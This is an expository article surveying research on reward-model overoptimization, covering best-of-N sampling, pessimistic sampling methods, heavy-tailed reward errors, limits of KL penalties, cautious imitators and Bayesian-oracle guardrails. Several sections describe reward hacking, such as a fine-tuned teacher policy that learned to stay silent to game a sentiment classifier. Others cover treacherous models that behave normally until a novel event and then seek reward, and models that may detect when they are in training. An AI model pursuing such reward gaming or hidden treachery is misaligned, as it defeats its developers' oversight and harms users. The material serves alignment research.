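The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base policy is 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. The matching quantilizer has a divergence of log N, which is almost one unit more when N is large.

The early papers suggest that best-of-N sampling originated outside the theory of quantilizers. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to learning to rank, a technique that others had used to order search results. Nakano and colleagues present best-of-N as an alternative to reinforcement learning that trades training for more computation when the model answers. Sampling several answers and keeping the best is also a simple enough idea to think of without a theorem. Stiennon and colleagues do describe the result as a mildly optimized policy, and MIRI researchers called the problem that quantilizers address "mild optimization", but the shared phrase is weak evidence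 that the theory influenced the method.

By 2022, researchers knew about both quantilization and best-of-N sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites Taylor's work as one approach to reducing overoptimization, though the body of the paper does not connect it with the best-of-N sampling it studies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilization and a best-of-k rule side by side. The two ideas were probably invented independently, but these documents don't settle the matter.

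### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, set out to measure reward overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 comparisons that it had labelled. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold score then followed

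d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants a and b that they fitted separately for each method. Under the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the base policy's level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

The two formulas were fitted to data, not derived from a theorem, but Gao and colleagues chose the one for best-of-N after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The simplest theory, which treats the proxy as the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, was less accurate. It predicts that true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. True quality did fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

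They also found that adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not change the gold score at a given divergence from the base policy, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so the fitted constants are now mainly of historical interest.

Aouad and colleagues later supplied a toy model that accounts for the early part of the curve. It treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality says that, for any t > 0, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy satisfies

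t·(average gain) ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best t shows that the average gain is at most σ√(2K). Quadrupling the divergence K therefore only doubles this bound, which is consistent with the initial square-root rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

The same model also implies a limit on what preference data can achieve. With M comparisons, the gain is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this bound by only 37%. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data, so this was a new prediction. Aouad and colleagues tested it with proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion.

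For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore confirms that data bring slowly diminishing returns, but it hardly distinguishes log M from √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger proxies. With realistic label noise, the fits dropped to about 95% or 96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The theorems limit the gain but don't describe how quality falls when optimization goes too far.

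### Why a small average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theory of that fall. They ask how well any method can do if it can only draw answers from the base policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between the predicted and true reward over the base policy's answers. An invented example shows how misleading this average can be.

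| Kind of answer | Base policy | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.96% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overrated | 0.04% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 2,500, so ε² is 0.0004 and ε is 0.02. Best-of-N then gives the following results.

| N | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 0.50 |
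| 10 | 90.1% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 35.2% | 60.9% | 3.9% | 0.72 |
| 250 | 7.3% | 83.2% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.60 |
| 8,192 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0.03 |

Drawing more answers improves the result at first, because some of the new ones are good. After about 250 draws, further draws mostly add overrated answers and make the result worse. With 8,192 draws, it is far worse than with no optimization.

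How hard the problem is depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base policy gives to the answers that a good policy would choose. Huang and colleagues compare each method with a target policy T and define the coverage coefficient

C = average of T(y)/B(y) over the answers that T gives

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If a target policy gives only the good answers in the table, each of them becomes 100 times as likely as before, so C = 100.

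For any method whatsoever, and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a case in which the method falls short of the target by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the base policy found a good answer once in 10,000 tries, C would be 10,000 and the shortfall 0.5. Extra computation can't remove the shortfall, because the average error can be small even when the error on a few answers is large. An error of 0.2 on the 1% of answers that matter adds 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to the average squared error, the same as an error of 0.02 on every answer.

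Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short by at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

once N is somewhat larger than C. The term C/N shrinks as more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The other term grows, and it follows from the N-fold bound. If no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the average squared error over the chosen answers can't exceed N·ε², so the average error can't exceed √(N·ε²).

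Huang and colleagues also prove that this growth can occur even when coverage is excellent. In a simplified construction, N is at most 1/ε², and the reward model overestimates a set of answers by √N·ε, enough to rank them first. The set has a total base probability of 1/N, so the average squared error is (1/N)·N·ε² = ε², as required. The N draws include at least one of these answers about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then picks one of them. With ε = 0.02, the expected loss is about 0.13 at N = 100 and 0.63 at N = 2,500.

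A developer can try to choose the N that balances the two terms. With that N, the shortfall grows as (C·ε²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't improve on this dependence on ε in general. For example, with C = 100 and ε = 0.001, that rate gives 0.046, compared with 0.01 for √(C·ε²).

### InferenceTimePessimism

To close this gap, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which in their definition equals ½(C_P − 1). Here C_P is the coverage coefficient of the chosen policy P itself. The reward model's average error over P's answers is at most √(C_P·ε²), so a penalty on C_P is a penalty on how wrong the predicted reward could be. That makes it a form of pessimism. The best policy under this penalty is

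P(y) = B(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight now grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from this policy without any training:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) over these answers is 1.
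3. Go through a batch of draws, accepting each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

According to the theory, β should be about ε/√C, which is 0.002 in the invented example. The threshold λ is then 0.71, and the ideal policy gives a good answer 94% of the time and an overrated one 6% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.85, compared with 0.79 for best-of-N with the best possible N and 0.72 for a KL penalty with the best possible β. The algorithm needs about 144 draws on average for each answer it accepts.

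Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible rate, √(C·ε²), and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Developers usually won't know C or ε, so they still have to tune β. But they can choose N based on the available compute, without having to limit it to prevent overoptimization.

χPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, applies the idea during training. It combines the χ² and KL penalties, and the result looks like DPO except that it uses the ratio P(y)/B(y) plus its logarithm instead of the logarithm alone. The normalizing constant still cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

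### The tests on mathematics and chemistry

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU). For each question, they drew about 20,000 answers from each model and resampled them to simulate many runs. The table shows some results for Mistral-7B, as percentage changes from the model's accuracy without selection.

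| Test | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| MATH | OASST | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +91.4% | +102.1% |

The pessimistic method had the higher average in 28 of the 44 combinations of language model, test and reward model, the lower in 15, and tied in one. It never did worse with OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, but it did worse in 7 of 11 cases with ArmoRM, the largest. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.

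The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report the best β for their own method but keep N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They acknowledge that best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned. The experiments therefore support the prediction that best-of-N can deteriorate and that pessimism protects against a poor reward model, but they don't show that pessimism gives better answers than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

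One plot suggests why pessimism can hurt performance when the reward model is good. For a sample GSM8K question, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. With enough draws, best-of-N would always answer that question correctly, so pessimism could only reduce accuracy.

The theory offers a reason for the near tie. Each answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and an ideal policy can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor. The largest ratio T(y)/B(y) then equals the average ratio, and Huang and colleagues prove that a tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. In other settings, the largest ratio can be far above the average. If a target policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the base policy produces once in a million tries, the ratio for that answer is 10,000, but the answer adds only 100 to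 C. Huang and colleagues expect such gaps when, for example, a test grades the quality of a whole proof, but they leave those experiments to future work. They also tried open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

### A different goal and a different verdict

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) argued in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the case against best-of-N depends on what it is used to maximize. They judge a policy by its win rate because people usually compare answers instead of scoring them. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins against the base policy, with ties counting half.

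| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Reward model's error | Average squared error | Share of pairs it orders wrongly |
| Coverage | Average of T(y)/B(y) | Target's probability in excess of M times the base policy's |
| Best-of-N with the right N | Can fall short of the best rate | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Can deteriorate | Can deteriorate |

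One argument against squared error is that multiplying every predicted reward by ten changes it greatly without changing which answer best-of-N picks. An error measure based on how answers are ranked avoids this problem and is closer to how developers train reward models.

The change of goal from average reward to win rate matters more. In cases that are bad for average reward, the large losses lie in answers that the base policy rarely gives. Under win rate, a terrible answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as an answer only slightly worse than its rival. In the invented example, lowering the true reward of overrated answers from 0 to −1,000 would leave every win rate unchanged, but the average true reward of best-of-100 would fall from 0.72 to below −38.

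Win rate is a sensible goal for making a chatbot's letters more pleasing, but it suits safety poorly when some errors are far more serious than others. A policy could win 99% of its comparisons and cause a disaster in the remaining 1%. Huang and colleagues' average reward accounts for severity, but only within the fixed range of rewards their theorems assume.

Sriraman and Block also propose a remedy for deterioration at large N. It amounts to a quantilizer with q = 1/M, where the developer sets M separately from the number of draws. They arrived at it by asking which policy maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty for making any answer more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. They do not cite Taylor's work. In the invented example, M = 100 gives a good answer about 96% of the time and an overrated one about 4% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.86. Drawing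 a million answers instead of ten thousand would hardly change these figures.

Sriraman and Block's theorem guarantees a win rate that does not decay as N grows, and they show that the χ² method can do much worse by this measure. The paper contains no experiments. M needs tuning just as N does, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever developers don't need protection at large N.

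### Obstacles to pessimism in practice

One way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* explains that this is often impractical because a high-quality reward model takes about as much computation to train as a base language model, so organizations typically train only one for each domain. InferenceTimePessimism and Sriraman and Block's method both need only one reward model. But Huang and colleagues tested only open models of at most about 7 billion parameters, and neither paper documents a laboratory using its method in a product.

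The expense of drawing more answers can also accidentally protect developers from selecting overrated ones. Nakano and colleagues chose 4, 16 or 64 draws, depending on model size, because those numbers used computing power efficiently. In the invented example, best-of-64 would return an overrated answer about 2.5% of the time, compared with 96% for best-of-8,192. As computation gets cheaper and developers draw more answers, this protection weakens unless the reward models also improve.

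## When a penalty for leaving the base model fails

Developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually count on the KL penalty to contain the reward model's errors. Two papers from 2024 describe cases where it won't, one involving reward models that very occasionally make enormous errors and the other involving base models that only approximate the people developers trust.

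### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward of an answer as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. Their results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

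With a heavy tail, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying close to the base model. To construct one, choose a high score t and a constant c, raise the total probability of the answers that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to compensate. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now scores at least t. If the base model scored above t with probability p, the KL divergence is roughly

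(c/t)·log[(c/t)/p]

Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this penalty goes to zero as t increases. In the invented example below, c is 10, and the base model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
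| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in every light-tailed one. Under the heavy tail, setting c to 10,000 and t to a billion would raise the average reward by 15,000, with a divergence of 0.0005.

Almost none of this gain is in the true value V. If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base model can't have a much higher average V, for the same reason that the penalty in the light-tailed column never becomes small. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

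The result for light tails is reassuring, provided that the error X is also independent of the true value V. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy reweights answers by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Given this independence, the first factor raises the average true value whatever the errors are. A weaker penalty raises it further, without limit if V has no upper limit.

Independence is a demanding condition. Suppose the true value V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right about every answer with V below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the average true value levels off as selection on the proxy gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit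 as 0. It works out at 1, but in either case stronger selection eventually stops helping.

### Which kind of tail reward models have

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

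Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also ran a search that edits a string token by token to raise its score. The best string scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, the same as best-of-N sampling with N of about 1.7 million, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

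The dangerous condition didn't appear in the two models tested, but that is a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed, independent errors also can't explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

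The theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist. Whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. Developers can use this result by checking the tail of the reward distribution and perhaps limiting the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games already clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping discards important information when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

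### A base model that only approximates people

Even an ideal penalty only keeps a policy close to the base model, which may do things that the people it imitates never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the trusted people never delete a customer's files, and a base model trained on their work does so once in 1,000 tasks. The people's divergence from the base model is 0.001. A fine-tuned model that deletes the files in 10% of tasks has a divergence of only 0.37 from the base model but an infinite divergence from the people.

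Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data does little to close this gap for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might be producing the people's actions. Before seeing any data, the imitator gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so shorter programs get more weight.

To see how the proof works, suppose the imitator has watched a shopkeeper for years without a power cut. One program in its collection predicts the shopkeeper well. Another makes the same predictions until the first power cut, after which it predicts whatever actions score highest on the proxy. The second program is longer by Δ bits because it needs code to recognize a power cut, compute the proxy and search for a plan. But both have made identical predictions so far, so the past data cannot change their relative weights, and the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ)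 times the weight of the first.

The same construction works for every program in the collection, so when the lights go out, reward-seeking makes up at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction. A policy that seeks reward from then on has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ·log 2, or 0.69 per bit of Δ, however long it goes on acting. An agent with a large enough KL budget could behave normally until something new happened and then use the whole budget at once.

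More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

However, a budget of 20 covers only 29 bits, surely too few for a program that can recognize an event and plan, so the theorem guarantees the agent nothing at that budget, although the agent may need a smaller budget than the bound implies. The argument for danger also assumes that nearly maximal reward requires something terrible, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to do it. Changing the measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation distance, which compares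 probabilities by subtraction, only actions that maximize expected proxy reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this failure by fine-tuning a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without further training, wrote the student's lines and served as the base policy. A classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

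The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary per-token penalty, which either prevented learning or became too small to matter once the policy found a good strategy. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

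The policies learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, which the classifier rated as neutral, or 0.5, and many empty lines could fit in a transcript. With a budget of 20, the policy used much of it on the first few silences and very little on the rest, because Mixtral readily continues a pattern of silence. This policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more rewards. With a budget of 10, the policy produced silence less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated plain Mixtral's teaching above the budget-10 policy's in 85% of comparisons and above the budget-20 policy's in 89%.

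With the same total budget, silences were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at a budget of 10, and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation. A budget of 10 spread over 256 tokens is only 0.04 per token, but it equals the divergence of best-of-N sampling with N at about 60,000.

The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning can push a base model into simple, unhelpful behavior with only a small one-time penalty. The policies also probably ended up further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, but they had no way to count.

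Other parts of the argument rest on the theorem alone. The conversations contained no unprecedented event, and nobody varied the amount of data behind the base model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not verify that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly. Silence is a simple policy whatever its purpose. Language models are prone to repetition anyway, which could explain why the silences incurred so little penalty, regardless of how a Bayesian treats new situations.

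### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious base policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This pessimistic imitator works as follows:

1. Rank all models of the demonstrator by posterior weight, meaning their plausibility given the data so far.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
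3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree. Use the remainder as the probability of asking the demonstrator what to do.

In the shop, the imitator would take a reward-seeking action after the power cut only if every kept model gave some probability to the shopkeeper taking it too. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. The true model, with prior weight w, stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

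Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the employee, and α was 10^(−14). At step 1,000, the kept models gave one combination of features for the second client probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

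The proven limit on questions is far weaker than this. With equal prior weights, it caps the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at about 2 × 10^50, though that sum couldn't exceed 32,768 over that many steps anyway. The limit implies that questions eventually become rare, but it is too loose to be useful for a run of this length.

The imitator is also intractable as stated, because running it over all programs would mean tracking the plausibility of infinitely many of them and finding the lowest probability that any kept program assigns. Someone must also set α well below w, whose value nobody knows, and the programs must include the true demonstrator. A handful of separately trained networks could stand in for the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every hypothesis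 that matters. They had no way to test the proposal on language models, and in 2024 they knew of no leading language model trained on this principle.

### Whether the guarantee covers a single network

Cohen announced the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is the problem that training may select a model with a goal of its own, which performs well as long as doing so serves that goal. Cohen cautioned in the post that preventing this in practice might not be easy, but the title led to a long argument.

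Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian, whereas developers get a neural network whose workings they don't control. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, which chooses among models that may themselves be treacherous. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought most of the danger lay in how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Ordinary training resembles a search for the single most plausible model, but the pessimistic imitator needs to compare several.

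Vanessa Kosoy thought developers could narrow this gap. Kosoy argued that solving the problem for perfect Bayesians is progress, because it exists even for them. Kosoy also suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks trained by the same process tend to make highly correlated predictions. If so, they could all make the same dangerous mistake, and their agreement would prove little. Measuring how often such networks make the same mistakes would do much to settle the disagreement.

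Paul Christiano raised a different difficulty, which applies even to a perfect Bayesian. If each treacherous model waits for a different moment to misbehave, the imitator may have to ask for help at each of those moments. If an honest model takes 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, around 2^100 treacherous models could have more prior weight. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the honest answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate and run a longer one. Neither had a way to measure these lengths. Cohen has remained optimistic about imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that advanced imitators threaten humanity with extinction, including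 one based on deceptive models.

### The Bayesian oracle

A system that only estimates risk could use the same idea to block another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of theories of the world, one of them correct. Averaging their risk estimates could give a low number even when the correct theory predicts harm. The system can instead use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

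| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The average chance of harm is 1.1%. The simplest cautious rule uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted chance of harm. Here that theory is C, which gives a risk of 60%. When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must predict a higher chance of harm, so the rule never underestimates the risk.

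An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are rarely independent draws. For the general case, where observations need not be independent, Bengio and colleagues keep theories by the same α rule as the pessimistic imitator and use the highest risk among those kept as the estimate. With α = 0.05, C is dropped and the estimate is 5%, while with α = 0.01, C is kept and the estimate is 60%. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true risk at every step.

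They tested both rules on an "exploding bandit" with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list shared by all arms determined which features raised the reward. A reward above a threshold blew up the machine and ended the episode, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With moderate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 1 in 20,000, well towards the overcautious end. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the rule with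 the guarantee to plain averaging, even in a problem small enough to compute exactly.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, along with estimating the posterior at realistic scale and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. They also ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in a neural-network risk estimator, which is the same overoptimization problem with the estimator in place of the reward model.

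### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio has since made a predictor of this kind the center of a research program at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the program, cites the oracle paper. The planned system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Among other uses, it would block risky actions by other AI systems.

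*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) followed with a formal safety case. It relies on the predictor being honest, meaning that its answers approximate a Bayesian posterior. Developers would first rewrite the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which this training does not encourage and its objective penalizes.

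The argument depends on stated assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test. Its definition of honesty allows for mistakes from a bad prior, too little data or too little computing power, so a predictor could be honest in this sense and still underestimate a danger. LawZero also excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the predictor.

A related worry is that a model might recognize when it is in training. LawZero lists a relevant experiment among its research. Researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell random noise from dropout, which switches off parts of a network and which developers have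 used mainly in training. Such a model might therefore have evidence about whether it is in training, whatever text it is reading. That would matter for any safety argument that treats good behavior in training as a sign of good behavior afterwards, though the experiment did not test whether models act on that evidence.

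## PAC guarantees for reward models and for factual accuracy

PAC guarantees also use good results in training as evidence of good results later, but they specify exactly when this inference holds. Jessica Taylor set out the conditions in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a concept learned from examples may not generalize to new settings.

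Taylor's first setting is uniform convergence. If a class of rules is small enough, every rule in it has nearly the same error rate on a random sample as on the population behind the sample. For a finite class H and m examples, a standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's two error rates differ by more than

√(log(2|H|/δ) / 2m)

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, that is about 3 percentage points. As with the driving system, the average error can be low despite failures at rare hazards, and the bound no longer holds if the population changes.

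Taylor also raised a problem that more data wouldn't solve. The framework requires a concept to be a function of a specific kind of input, which for moral concepts might be written descriptions of decisions. An autonomous system would first have to turn its own model of the world into such descriptions, and it isn't clear how to produce them if people can't understand that model.

### A reward model that is right 99% of the time

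A reward model is also a learned concept, and strong optimization, such as best-of-N sampling, can select for its rare errors. A simpler example shows how much regret a small average error allows.

Suppose a support assistant has 100 stock replies to a complaint, each making up 1% of the reward model's training data. One reply solves the problem and has a true reward of 0.9. Another falsely promises a refund and has a true reward of 0. The other 98 each have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores 99 replies correctly but gives the false promise a score of 1, so its average error is only 0.01. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring reply makes the false promise every time and earns 0, so its regret is 0.9 per complaint. Picking replies at random would earn 0.499 on average.

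Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. Their general construction works like the example. It uses a high-regret policy whose actions together make up less than a share ε of the training data, and a reward model that gives those actions the top score but is right about everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's average error is below ε, yet the high-regret policy is optimal according to its scores.

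They also prove something more reassuring, that a low enough error does guarantee low regret when the data cover every action. The bandit case takes two steps. The policy picks an action that the reward model scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its regret can't exceed the sum of the reward model's errors on those two actions. If every action makes up at least a share s of the data, those errors add at least s times their sum to the average error ε. Hence

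regret ≤ ε/s

In the support example, ε and s are both 0.01, so the bound allows a regret of 1. Keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error of 0.001. If the rarest reply appeared once in a million examples, the error would need to be one in ten million. The papaya formula gives about 184 million examples for that error, even with error-free labels and only a million candidate reward models, one of them perfect. Language models can write far more than a million different answers, so the rarest would appear even less often. The guarantee is true but requires more data than developers can obtain.

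Fluri and colleagues also show that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the assistant's base policy uses all 100 replies equally often, the assistant still makes the false promise 49% of the time after training with a penalty of strength β = 0.1. In this example, every value of β gives a lower average true reward than no optimization.

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. But accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores lie so close together that training against it can take arbitrarily long.

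The practical lesson from Fluri and colleagues' theorem is to test a reward model on the optimized policy's outputs as well as on held-out data from the original source. Stiennon and colleagues were already taking this precaution in 2020, before the theorem, by collecting comparisons of their newest policies' summaries. The theorem shows why the precaution is needed and why no fixed test score can replace it.

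### From writing statements to recognizing them

The second use of PAC-style reasoning concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Assume that the training distribution contains no falsehoods. In the recognition test, half the items are valid statements from that distribution and half are random falsehoods from E. Any language model can take this test, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. Then

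(rate of false output) ≥ 2 · (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

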